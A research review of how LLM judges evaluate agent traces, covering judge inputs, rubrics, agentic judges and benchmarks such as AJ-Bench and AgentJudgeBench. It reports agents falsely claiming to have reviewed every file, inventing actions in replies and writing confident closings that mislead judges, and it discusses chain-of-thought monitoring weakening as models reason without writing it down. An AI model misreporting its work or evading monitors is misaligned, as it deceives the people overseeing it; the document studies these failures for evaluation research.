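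In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents overclaim on ordinary work. They asked agents running 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files that fit in the models' context windows. Code counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. An LLM judge then compared the agent's report with the list of unread files.

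The agents left at least one file unread in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 53% of these incomplete runs, they explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27% they did not disclose that they had left files unread. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that had read every file.

An agent's claim to have performed an action it never performed is too serious for a judge to average into an overall score. In the customer support study by Laskar and colleagues, a single such claim fails the whole conversation, whatever its other scores.

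### Mohammadi's planted faults

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) plants known faults in correct runs to test, without human labels, whether judges catch such problems. A script handles requests at a simulated support desk. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy and checks eligibility before it pays a refund or passes the case on. Another program then adds one fault to a run, such as a skipped eligibility check or an invented promise in the reply. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, with 50 for each of six types of fault. In 175 of the faulty runs, the customer still got the right refund or referral.

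A judge using the small model Qwen2.5 14B flagged 45% of those 175 runs. Im summarises this as judges catching 45% of the defects in a trace when the final answer was correct. But this judge read only the request and the final reply, not the trace, and most of the faults had left the reply unchanged.

The judge also flagged 33% of the clean runs. When Mohammadi compared faulty runs with the clean runs they came from, the judge flagged the faulty ones only about five percentage points more often. The 45% therefore mostly reflects the judge's tendency to flag runs, faulty or not.

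| Judge | Faults caught, outcome right | Faults caught, outcome wrong | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, reply only | 45% | 84% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, every step | 77% | 98% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, every step | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Eight coded rules | 43% | 100% | 0% |

Llama has the best detection rates in the table, but it is useless as a judge because it flagged nearly everything. Qwen did much better when it saw the whole trace and was told to check every step. The instructions mattered as well as the trace. In a later test with 200 faults that left the reply unchanged, Qwen caught all of them when told to check each step, but only 138 when it saw every step and was told to judge only the reply.

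Even the step-by-step judge caught only 9 of 50 invented promises. One reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although nothing in the trace mentioned a subscription. The judge found the steps correct and approved the run. Checking the final message against the trace probably needs to be a separate task.

Planted faults may also be easier to catch than natural ones. Mohammadi had Qwen act as the agent in 60 further episodes, and the coded checks found a fault in 13. The step-by-step judge flagged only six of these. In the seven it missed, the agent had stopped after looking up the order and written a reply that sounded like a resolution.

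### Whether stated reasoning drives the action

An agent's reasoning can agree with a tool call without having caused it. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which an evaluator can assess from traces, from mechanistic faithfulness, which an evaluator can test only by changing the reasoning and observing the effect. A judge that only reads traces therefore can't establish mechanistic faithfulness.

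Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such experiments in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, using gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that had to find a key and reach a goal in a grid. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. In the median case, its preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. But when they inserted reasoning from a different decision, the move followed the inserted text. So the reasoning does influence the action, but much of it may come after the model has in effect decided.

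Other results suggest that reasoning partly influences an agent's actions. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), an agent chose the better of two actions 86.5% of the time with its own reasoning and 80.75% without it. Reasoning can also leave out an important factor. *Mind the GAP* cites work by Chen and colleagues in which models that used a hint mentioned it in fewer than 20% of cases.

Some researchers still consider a model's written reasoning valuable evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that monitoring this reasoning can reveal an intent to misbehave, although some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. Mohammadi cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues which found that monitors that read the reasoning can far outperform those that see only actions and outputs. Even *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026), which holds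 that the real reasoning happens in the model's hidden states, accepts that traces are more informative when they contain explicit tool steps.

However, reasoning can also mislead the judge. Verdicts can change when only the stated reasoning changes, and monitoring can fail when that reasoning is the main clue, a problem Brodsky (2026) describes in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*.

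Confident final messages can also mislead judges. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that LLM judges rated runs with phrases such as "successfully updated" as more likely to be complete, whether or not the database had changed. Removing the agents' own words did not solve the problem. With or without them, no judge scored above 0.65 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means perfectly separating true successes from false ones.

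Both positions allow a judge to use reasoning mainly to find faults. If an agent writes that it has not checked the policy and then pays, the judge has good reason to look closer. When an agent writes that it has checked the policy, the judge should look for the tool call that shows this. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) also recommends testing separately whether reasoning is faithful and whether it is valid, since an honest account of a decision can still contain a bad argument.

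Stated reasoning may become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning, partly because they can do more without writing it down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that help monitors are already weakening. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that in the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra used no written working to solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

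## What a judge reads and how it reaches a verdict

If agents write down less of their reasoning, a judge depends more on its other inputs. Whoever sets up the judge chooses those inputs, as well as its instructions, the form of its verdict and how much of the run it judges at once.

### The inputs

Each input makes some errors visible. In the invented shop, it would work like this:

| Input | What the judge can check with it | Example of an error it may miss without it |
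|---|---|---|
| Customer's request | Whether the agents did everything the customer asked | The customer wanted two refunds and got one |
| Tool schemas | Whether the tools exist and whether a better one was available | The agent called a photo-checking tool that the shop does not have |
| Trace | What each agent did, and in what order | The agent paid before it looked up the order |
| Policy document | Whether the shop's rules allowed the refund | Damaged items need a photo |
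| Reference | Whether the result matches a known correct one | The judge makes the same mistake as the agent |
| Final state | What the database now contains | The payment failed after the last entry in the trace |

A better model cannot make up for a missing input. Mohammadi argues that if a fault does not change the text the judge reads, the judge gets identical text for the faulty run and the clean run it came from, so it will flag both equally often. In all 151 such pairs, Mohammadi's reply-only judge returned the same verdict, confidence and explanation for both runs.

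Having the trace does not guarantee a good verdict either. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a judge read the question, the full tool trace and the answer, and decided whether the trace supported every factual claim. Its verdicts matched those of a rule-based check on 77.6% of 1,917 traces, but kappa was only 0.09. The rule accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge 6.4%. The judge and the rule seem to have measured different things. The figures imply that the rule rejected about three fifths of the answers the judge accepted, which doesn't fit the paper's explanation that the judge treats the rule as necessary but not sufficient.

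Long traces create another problem, because evaluators may cut them to save money or to fit them into the judge's context window. In one test, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) had judges assess 292 runs by web agents. The judges saw every action, but only the first 400 characters of the reasoning at each step and 12,000 characters of the final page, without screenshots. The LLM judges that wrote out their verdicts had F1 scores of 84 to 90% for detecting when an agent had repeated itself, but only 27 to 34% for detecting unwanted side effects. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) and recall (the share of real cases flagged).

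Cutting the traces may explain part of the difference, because repetition shows up in a list of actions, while a side effect may be visible only on an earlier page that the judge never received. But the test did not compare cut traces with full ones, and only 19 of the runs had side effects. Longer inputs can also distract a judge. In *StepShield* (2026), a judge watching for rogue behaviour did slightly better when given the last five steps than when given all the earlier ones.

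### The instructions

A rubric lists the criteria for the verdict and how to score them. The prompt published in Laskar and colleagues' customer support study is a fairly complete example. The judge scores the agent from 1 to 5 on each of five criteria: following the workflow, using tools correctly, respecting guardrails, communicating well and resolving the request efficiently. It also classifies how the task ended and flags any claim of an action that the agent never performed.

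Much of the prompt covers borderline cases. Saying "I'm connecting you with a representative" does not count as a false claim unless the agent had a transfer tool. A tool call that visibly fails counts as a tool error, not a false claim. The judge must also assess the agent only on information the agent could have seen. Otherwise, the judge might blame the agent for not knowing a fact that appears only in the scenario's success criteria.

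The prompt doesn't define the difference between a 3 and a 4 on the scale, although a conversation needs at least a 4 to pass on workflow adherence. Gemma 4 31B gave an average score of 3.03 on this criterion, and GPT-5.5 gave 2.35 for the same agents and scenarios.

The judge gives a default score of 5 for guardrails when the scenario does not test one. Guardrails got the highest average of the five criteria. Laskar and colleagues infer that policy violations were comparatively rare, but the default probably also explains some of the high average. A default of "not applicable" would have avoided this problem.

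Many prompts require the judge to justify its verdict. *AJ-Bench* (2026) has the judge write a detailed analysis before giving a true or false verdict, while Laskar and colleagues ask for the explanation after the scores. A language model writes its output in order, so an explanation written after the scores cannot have influenced them, though a model that reasons before answering may already have done the analysis. A later explanation is still useful if it cites specific turns, because a person can look them up.

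### The verdict

The simplest output is pass or fail, which is enough to block a release but not to fix the system. Scores for each criterion show roughly where the problem is. A list of errors is the most useful output for developers and the hardest to get right, because the judge must give the type and location of each error.

Mohammadi's step-by-step judge named the exact step for 84% of the faults it detected. Some of the misses depend on how the faults were labeled. When an agent stopped too early, the correct label was the last step it had taken, so a judge that named the missing next step got no credit.

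Some judges return a probability instead, so someone must choose a threshold. In the web-agent test, the small model Kev-4B never gave a side effect a probability above 0.425, so with the obvious threshold of 0.5 it reported no side effects.

A judge can also compare two traces and pick the better one. *BabelJudge* (2026) warns that judges may prefer the longer trace even if the extra steps add nothing, and may overlook invented tools or wrong argument values. It tests for these errors by damaging a good trace and checking whether the judge prefers the original. Even with a reliable preference, the shop would not know whether either trace was acceptable.

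### One call, one turn, one handoff or the whole run

In a multi-agent system, the verdict also depends on how much of the run the judge assesses at once. Consider the refund that the shop paid without a photo:

- **One tool call.** The refund call has the right order number and amount. It looks wrong only if the judge also has the policy and knows that no photo arrived.
- **One agent's turn.** The refund agent acted sensibly on the message it received, so a judge that sees only this turn may well pass it.
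- **One handoff.** The triage agent passed on the customer's claim as a fact. To notice this, the judge needs both the handoff message and what the triage agent knew when it wrote it.
- **The whole run.** The judge can see that nobody asked for a photo, but a single score for the run doesn't show which agent should have asked.

*FlowCompile* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to evaluate single turns. The system looks for combinations of models that make a fixed workflow fast and accurate. A strong model such as GPT-5 runs the whole workflow on problems with known answers. A judge then reads the problem, the correct answer, the full trace, and the prompt and output of one agent. It returns true if that agent did its part well and helped to produce the answer. The outputs that pass become references.

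Next, other models take the same turn with the same input. Code checks the results where it can, for example by comparing mathematical answers or running programs. A second judge compares each of the remaining outputs with the reference. This judge doesn't see what happens later in the workflow, but it must fail any output that lacks key information the next agents need.

Judging turns separately saves computation because the results can be reused. If two agents work in sequence and each is right 90% of the time, FlowCompile estimates that the workflow is right 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. It can estimate accuracy for thousands of combinations without running them. But the estimate assumes that the agents' errors are independent, and an agent may do worse with another model's messages than with the ones it was tested on. Li and colleagues accept that the estimate is approximate and use it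 mainly to rank the combinations.

The first judge is also told in its prompt that the workflow as a whole produced a high-quality answer, which may lead it to overrate agents that contributed little.

Legrand, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mimosa Framework*, take the opposite approach and judge the whole run. Mimosa designs teams of agents for scientific computing tasks. After each run, a judge gives four scores between 0 and 1:

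- goal alignment, *g*
- collaboration, *c*, which covers whether data passed correctly between agents and how they handled errors
- output quality, *q*
- plausibility of the answer, *a*

The overall score is the mean of the four scores, J = (*g* + *c* + *q* + *a*) / 4. The model that designed the team then reads the judge's feedback and makes one change, such as adding an agent, rewriting a prompt or redirecting a message. Mimosa keeps the change if J rises, and stops after ten rounds or once J reaches 0.9.

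This judge can detect when two good agents work badly together, which FlowCompile's judges cannot. But averaging the scores can hide the problem. A run with 0.65 for collaboration and full marks for everything else averages 0.91, so the search would stop with a faulty handoff still in place. Claude Opus 4.5 both designs and judges the teams, so it may also favour its own designs.

Legrand and colleagues sensibly base their reported results on separate scripts that check the outputs against known answers, rather than on the judge's scores. By that measure, Mimosa solved 43.1% of 102 tasks with DeepSeek V3.2. The paper does not establish how closely the judge's scores follow real success.

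### Judges that gather evidence

All the judges described so far work with the text they receive, but an agentic judge can look for more evidence. Zhuge and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024 as Agent-as-a-Judge. Their judge used tools to inspect the files a programming agent had produced.

In their survey, You and colleagues define such a judge by a loop:

*aₜ* ~ π(· | *sₜ*)

*oₜ* = Ω(*aₜ*)

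*sₜ₊₁* = *u*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*, *oₜ*)

ŷ = *g*(*s_T*)

Here *sₜ* is what the judge has established by step *t*. The judge's policy π chooses the next check *aₜ*, and Ω returns the result *oₜ*. The function *u* then adds *oₜ* to *sₜ*. After *T* steps, *g* produces the verdict ŷ from everything established.

Suppose the trace in the expired-card case ends before the payment system responds. The judge starts with the trace and the shop's policy. It looks up the payment for order A-1042 and finds that the card has expired. It then checks whether the shop paid in some other way, finds nothing, and fails the run.

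The survey's definition requires at least one step that obtains evidence, verifies something specific or revises a judgement after another check. A fixed sequence of tests can qualify, but asking the same judge three times and taking a vote does not. A debate between judges who respond to one another's arguments also qualifies, even if none of them opens a file, so the survey's term is broader than "agentic judge" as used here.

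### AJ-Bench

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, tested how much access to the environment helps. The benchmark has 155 tasks and 516 recorded runs in three domains:

| Domain | Tasks | Runs | What the judge can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 61 | 183 | Open web pages and check the claims |
| Data systems | 42 | 229 | Read files or query a database |
| Office software | 52 | 104 | Inspect PowerPoint, Word and Excel documents on a computer |

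For data systems and office software, the researchers replayed each run's actions to rebuild its final state, which the judge could inspect before deciding whether the run had succeeded. Most labels come from people or from scripts that people checked, but the labels for 27 of the search runs come from a majority vote of six language models.

Tools improved F1 by about 13 points for both of the judges in the main comparison:

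| Judge | Average F1 without tools | Average F1 with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | Not in this comparison |
| Passing everything | about 67 | about 67 |

The last row is not in the paper but follows from the published error rates. A judge that passed everything would have beaten both GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V3.2 when they had no tools. With tools, GPT-5 mini beat that baseline by only about five points. Gemini 3 Pro without tools also did better than GPT-5 mini with them, so access to the environment does not fully replace a stronger model.

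F1 also does not show which errors the tools prevented. The next table separates bad runs that the judge passed from good runs that it failed. For deep search, where the agent answers questions that take several steps of research, the table counts individual items in an answer instead of runs.

| Judge and task | Bad passed, no tools | Bad passed, tools | Good failed, no tools | Good failed, tools |
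|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, Excel | 37% | 9% | 35% | 25% |
| GPT-5 mini, files | 42% | 38% | 34% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, files | 50% | 49% | 30% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, deep search | 21% | 36% | 49% | 17% |

On Excel tasks, GPT-5 mini made far fewer false passes when it had tools. DeepSeek V3.2 mostly became better at recognising good work. It still passed half of the bad runs on file tasks even when it could read the files, and its false passes increased in deep search. Better recognition of good work is worth much less to someone who wants to stop bad refunds.

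When the judge erred, it had usually looked at the evidence. On file tasks, DeepSeek misread what a tool returned in about 56% of its errors and drew the wrong conclusion from correct evidence in about 37%. One task was to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder. The judge found that a copy of each file was still in the old folder and recognized that a strict reading of the task forbade this, but it passed the run because it considered the agent's interpretation "defensible". In another case, the judge correctly concluded that a required file did not exist, but the system recorded a pass. Shi and colleagues suspect that the judge ran out of tokens or that the software read the wrong part of its output.

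Raising the judge's turn limit from 1 to 32 helped, mostly at the low end of that range. More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high.

### When tools make a judge worse

Tools can also help a judge search a long recording. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested this with recordings of people using computers, with a median length of 121 steps. Annotators recorded pairs of similar tasks, and the researchers created failures by swapping their instructions. In one case, the instruction is to put a triangle in a logo, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, colouring it and exporting the file without trouble.

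Some judges received the whole recording at once. Others worked as coding agents and chose which screenshots to open. The table gives balanced accuracy on the harder recordings. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on good runs and the accuracy on bad runs, so guessing scores 50%.

| Judge | Whole recording at once | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% |
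| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% |

With tools, Qwen accepted 75% of the good runs, down from 94%, and became only slightly better at rejecting bad ones. One likely reason for the difference from AJ-Bench is that these tools gave the judges no evidence beyond what was already in the recording, so a judge that chose the wrong screenshots could only lose information.

You et al. found similarly uneven results on benchmarks where the judge picks the better of two fixed answers. On JudgeBench, the best agentic judge scored 66.7% and the best ordinary one 67.7%. The judges used different underlying models, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the tools.

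Tools also make judging more expensive, slower and riskier. Shi and colleagues used only two agentic judges in their main comparison because of the expense. Delays accumulate when each check depends on the previous one, as You and colleagues point out. A web page or file may contain instructions meant to manipulate the judge. A judge with write access could also change the data it is supposed to inspect, which read-only access prevents. In a live shop, the judge would also need a copy of the database from the end of the episode, because the records may change before it inspects them.

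### Code first, then the judge

Many checks need neither an agentic judge nor an ordinary one. FlowCompile uses code whenever an exact comparison is possible, and Laskar and colleagues combine the two more closely. Their procedure has three stages:

1. Code runs its simple checks on tool use and on whether the conversation ended.
2. The judge receives these findings with the conversation, the agent's instructions, the available tools and the success criteria. It fills in the rubric.
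3. Code computes the final result from the judge's answers and its own checks.

To pass, a conversation must end in success, an appropriate transfer to a person, or a correct statement that the request is out of scope. It must also score at least 4 on both workflow adherence and guardrail compliance, contain no false claim of an action, and fail none of the coded checks.

This is a good way to divide the work because the judge cannot overrule a fact that code has established, and an excellent tone cannot make up for a false claim. Anyone can also change a threshold without rerunning the judge.

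The judges still disagreed on what the coded checks left them to decide. On average, two judges gave the same final verdict on 84.2% of conversations, with a mean kappa of 0.52. These figures overstate how well they agreed on their own part of the task, because about a fifth of the conversations failed the coded checks and so automatically got a final verdict of fail from every judge. On the remaining conversations, agreement was probably closer to 80%.

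The passing rule also leaves out the score for correct tool use. In principle, an agent could call a tool with a wrong argument and still pass if the judge considered the task complete and the workflow followed. A shop that adopted this design would need one more coded check to compare the refund with the price in the order record.

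## How judges score tool-call plans against a rule-based reference

When code and an LLM judge score the same plans separately, the difference between their scores shows how far the judge can replace the code. Verma and colleagues measured this difference on a large scale with AgentJudgeBench, using models available in April 2026.

The benchmark has 3,808 records from 15 business domains, such as IT support and contract management. An automated pipeline generated the scenarios, the tools and the expected calls. Each request has an easy, a medium and a hard version. The harder versions are worded more vaguely, but the expected calls stay the same.

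Five models wrote plans for these requests: SmolLM3-3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4. About 6% of the plans were excluded, mostly because they were not valid JSON, which left 53,608. Six judges then scored each remaining plan twice, once with the expected calls in the prompt and once without them, for a total of 321,648 pairs of evaluations.

Verma and colleagues chose invented data because company logs rarely come with a certified right answer. Invented data is reasonable for comparing judges under controlled conditions, but the absolute scores may not carry over to live systems, where agents see what their tools return and may need more than five calls.

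### Measuring agreement with the scorer

The judge gives a plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of the four things the rule-based scorer marks: tools, argument names, order and coverage. If the scorer's mark is *p* and the judge's mark is *ℓ*, then

match = 1 − |*p* − *ℓ*|

The plan's alignment is the average of its four matches, written as a percentage.

In the plan for the $184.73 purchase, Llama 3.3 70B swapped two independent calls. The scorer gave the plan 0.33 for order and 1 for everything else. The judge QwQ-32B gave it 1 throughout, because the plan calculated both deviations before combining them. Alignment is (1 + 1 + 0.33 + 1) / 4, or 83.3%.

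The judge lost nearly 17 points here for what was arguably the better verdict. Alignment measures agreement with the scorer's rules, which differ slightly from the judge's instructions, so a judge that followed its instructions perfectly would still lose alignment in two ways. First, the judge is told to assess whether the order is logical, while the scorer compares positions. Second, the judge is told never to lower the score for optional arguments, while the scorer gives half marks to a call with arguments the reference did not use.

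The three-point scale also lowers every judge's alignment. If a plan leaves out one of four expected tools, the scorer gives 0.75 for coverage, but the closest scores a judge can give are 0.5 and 1, both 0.25 away. In the shop example, where the agent skipped the policy check and sent an unexpected email, the scorer gave 0.5, 0.625, 0.5 and 0.75, so a judge could reach at most 90.6% alignment.

In an appendix on scales, Verma and colleagues converted every 0.5 into a 0 or a 1, choosing whichever agreed with the rule-based scorer. This helped the judges that gave 0.5 most often. GPT-OSS-20B, which gave 0.5 in 26.5% of its marks, rose from 84.0% to 97.0% and from fifth place to first. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion inflates such scores, yet they recommend GPT-OSS-20B to developers who need pass-or-fail judgments. Those developers could not make the same conversion, because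 it requires the scorer's answer.

A human reviewed the scorer's marks on 120 hard records, but the results do not show whose marks are better. When the researchers replaced the 35 marks the reviewer had rejected with the reviewer's own, GPT-OSS-120B came first among the judges and QwQ-32B dropped from first to third. Changing 35 of 480 marks can move a judge's average by at most 7.3 points, yet four of the six judges fell by more than that, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10.2. These figures cannot be right unless the comparison also changed something else.

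### Hard queries and the judge that always gives full marks

For every combination of judge and plan-writing model, alignment fell as the wording of the queries got harder. On average, it fell from 88.9% on easy queries to 80.9% on hard ones when the judges saw the expected calls, and from 90.5% to 78.6% when they did not, a drop about 1.5 times as large.

Without the expected calls, according to Verma and colleagues, all six judges converge on hard queries to between 77 and 82%, whatever their size. They call this a structural ceiling. Their own results table shows a wider range:

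| Model that wrote the hard plans | Lowest judge | Highest judge | Always full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 69.0% | 73.3% | 65.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9% | 79.0% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 81.2% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.1% | 81.7% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3% | 84.6% | 84.5% |

Only two of the five rows lie entirely within the stated band. The judges give similar scores, never differing by more than 4.3 points on the same model's plans, but how high those scores are depends mostly on which model wrote the plans.

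The last column explains much of this. If a judge gives every plan a 1, its match on each plan equals the scorer's mark, so its alignment is the plans' average mark. On the hard plans by Llama 3.3 70B, this judge would do as well as the best real ones without reading the plans. The paper gives 50% as the expected alignment of a judge whose marks are unrelated to the scorer's, but that baseline is far too low when most plans are good.

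Under the version of the prompt without expected calls, the judge must default to a score of 1.0 unless there is a clear structural violation, and the prompt later repeats that the judge should prefer 1.0. To test the effect of this instruction, the researchers changed the default to 0.5. Average alignment on hard queries rose by 5.6 points for plans by SmolLM3-3B and 4.1 points for plans by Llama 3.1 8B, but by at most 1.0 point for the other three models. They conclude that task difficulty limits alignment for capable models.

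The scorer may also reject some good plans, which no change of prompt would fix. It rated GPT-5.4's plans for the easy queries below those of SmolLM3-3B, a far smaller and weaker model (82.0% against 83.5%). It is hard to believe that GPT-5.4's plans were actually worse. GPT-5.4 may have chosen sensible tools or extra steps that the expected plan did not contain.

GPT-5.4 was also one of the judges. It rated the order of steps in its own plans 0.17 higher than the scorer did, but rated the order in other models' plans at most 0.01 higher. The data can't show whether GPT-5.4 favoured its own plans or correctly accepted orders that the scorer rejects.

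The hard wording may also have made the expected calls less reliable. Three language models checked 198 of the rewritten requests. All three agreed in only 76.8% of cases that the hard version still needed the same tools, although GPT-5.4 was much stricter than the other two. They agreed in only 58.1% of cases that the medium version was harder than the easy one, so the step from medium to hard is better evidence about difficulty.

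### When the judge sees the expected calls

Giving a judge the right answer should help it. The next table shows each judge's alignment, averaged over the five models and three difficulty levels.

| Judge | With expected calls | Without | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 88.0% | 85.2% | +2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 84.9% | +2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.4% | 85.4% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.7% | 85.9% | −1.2 |
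| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.0% | 84.4% | −0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.7% | 85.3% | −3.6 |
| Always full marks | 83.0% | 83.0% | 0.0 |

The paper reports losses of 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for Gemini, which match the averages without GPT-5.4's plans. Including those plans makes the losses a little smaller, but Gemini is still below the judge that always gives full marks.

Most of the loss came from the marks for order, where Gemini's agreement with the scorer fell from 80.4% to 64.2%. Verma and colleagues suggest that the judges penalise harmless variations from the expected order. But the scorer penalises the same variations, so a judge that did so should agree with it more.

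Their case studies show Gemini making the opposite mistake. In one, a user asks for the growth rate of bacteria in a cheese that was left out, a safe storage temperature and the shelf life at that temperature. The plan omits the shelf-life call, and the scorer gives it 0.67 for order. Gemini gives it 0.5 when it isn't shown the expected calls and 1 when it is.

Generosity cannot explain the overall loss either, because a judge that errs only by being too generous can never do worse than one that always gives full marks. On the easy plans by Llama 3.3 70B, giving every plan full marks would have scored 96.1%, while Gemini with the expected calls scored 90.5%. Gemini must have rated many plans lower than the scorer did, and none of the published cases shows why.

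To test whether the judges used the expected calls at all, the researchers replaced those calls with ones from a different record of the same shape. On hard queries, Gemini's alignment was 78.9% with either the right or the wrong calls, and 84.6% with none. QwQ-32B stayed at about 84.5% in all three conditions. The researchers conclude that Gemini anchors to any reference it is given, while QwQ-32B reasons independently when the reference makes no sense.

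If Gemini had compared each plan with the wrong list, though, it should have rejected nearly every tool, and its alignment should have fallen sharply. It seems more likely that having a list, or the wording around it, made Gemini stricter in general. The paper describes the two prompts as identical apart from the expected calls, but only the prompt without those calls tells the judge to accept any tool that plausibly helps.

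The test also conflicts with the main results, in which Gemini scored 82.2% and QwQ-32B 87.5% on the same hard plans with the right calls. If those figures are correct, the wrong calls lowered each judge's score by about three points, and the claim that Gemini did equally well with either list is false.

There is better evidence that a reference can make judges too strict. In their study of spoken requests, Laskar and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the same responses with and without the expected tool call. Both judges gave all three models lower scores when they saw the expected call. For example, when a user asked about the capital of Jamaica, one model correctly answered Kingston. Both judges accepted this answer without the reference, but marked it wrong when they saw that the reference was a search call.

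Whether a judge should penalize an agent for answering from memory depends on what the reference is for. A company may require its agent to look facts up, in which case answering from memory breaks a rule. If the reference is only one good way to respond, the judge shouldn't penalize the agent for departing from it. The judge has no way to determine which case applies unless the prompt specifies it.

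Judges can also ignore a reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the correct answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade by the answer provided. With randomly swapped answers to science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about the same as guessing. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. When the swapped answer matched the judge's own answer, the drop almost disappeared.

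This failure probably matters less for most tool calls, because judges have no priors about an invented tool. It could matter for a shop with unusual refund rules, where a judge might apply the usual rules instead without indicating it.

References can improve a judge's accuracy, especially when the prompt explains how to use them. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that 11 open-weight judges averaged 72.3% accuracy on text tasks with a standard prompt and no reference, 74.0% with a similar prompt that included a reference, and 77.7% with a prompt designed around the reference. For tool calls, such a prompt should at least specify whether a plan may use different tools, call them in a different order or add steps.

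### Rubrics, reasoning and temperature

The rubric had the largest effect of any setting that Verma and colleagues tested. When Qwen3-32B judged plans by Llama 3.3 70B, a prompt that defined each score raised alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points compared with a prompt that only asked for an assessment. When QwQ-32B judged plans by SmolLM3-3B, the rubric raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy queries and 2.4 on medium ones, but lowered it by 0.8 on hard ones.

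The rubric also included an instruction to default to full marks, which the shorter prompt lacked. That may account for both results. The instruction helps when most plans are good, as Llama 3.3 70B's were, and hurts on SmolLM3-3B's hard plans, which were the worst in the benchmark. A fairer test would add the definitions and this instruction separately.

Step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference for QwQ-32B. In 24 comparisons with reasoning switched on and off, alignment never changed by more than 0.3 points. This may be because the task requires little reasoning, since the judge starts from full marks and checks only names and structure.

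Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, moved average alignment by at most 0.6 points for one judge and 0.25 for another. Verma and colleagues treat this as a limit on how much a judge's scores vary between runs, but many individual verdicts can change in opposite directions and cancel out in an average over thousands of plans. They have not yet run the judges repeatedly on the same plans.

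Prometheus-2, a model trained specifically to judge, scored only 57 to 69%. For each of the five models' plans, it would have scored higher by giving every plan full marks. It used its own prompt template and a five-point scale, which may partly explain the low scores.

### Do several judges help?

When the prompt included the expected calls, pairs of judges gave the same mark 79.1% of the time on average, with a mean kappa of 0.42. The closest pair, QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, had a kappa of 0.61, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B had a kappa of 0.23. In both pairs, about 95% of the disagreements involved a mark of 0.5, so one judge rarely marked something entirely right when the other marked it entirely wrong.

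Without the expected calls, agreement between the judges rose to 92.6%. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the judges giving full marks by default, which does inflate the raw figure. But kappa, which corrects for this, also rose, to 0.56. The judges therefore seem to have noticed some of the same things, though these may not have been real faults.

Averaging all six judges was no better than using GPT-5.4 alone. On hard queries without the expected calls, the panel scored 79.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 79.8%. A panel can correct a judge's mistakes only if the other judges do not make them too.

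Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often they do. Nine models from seven companies decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then *k* judges are worth about

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. Here φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Choosing models from different companies barely helped, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made the errors more correlated.

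| Task | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same question with other texts (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which explanation is more likely? (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Which of two replies is better? (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% |

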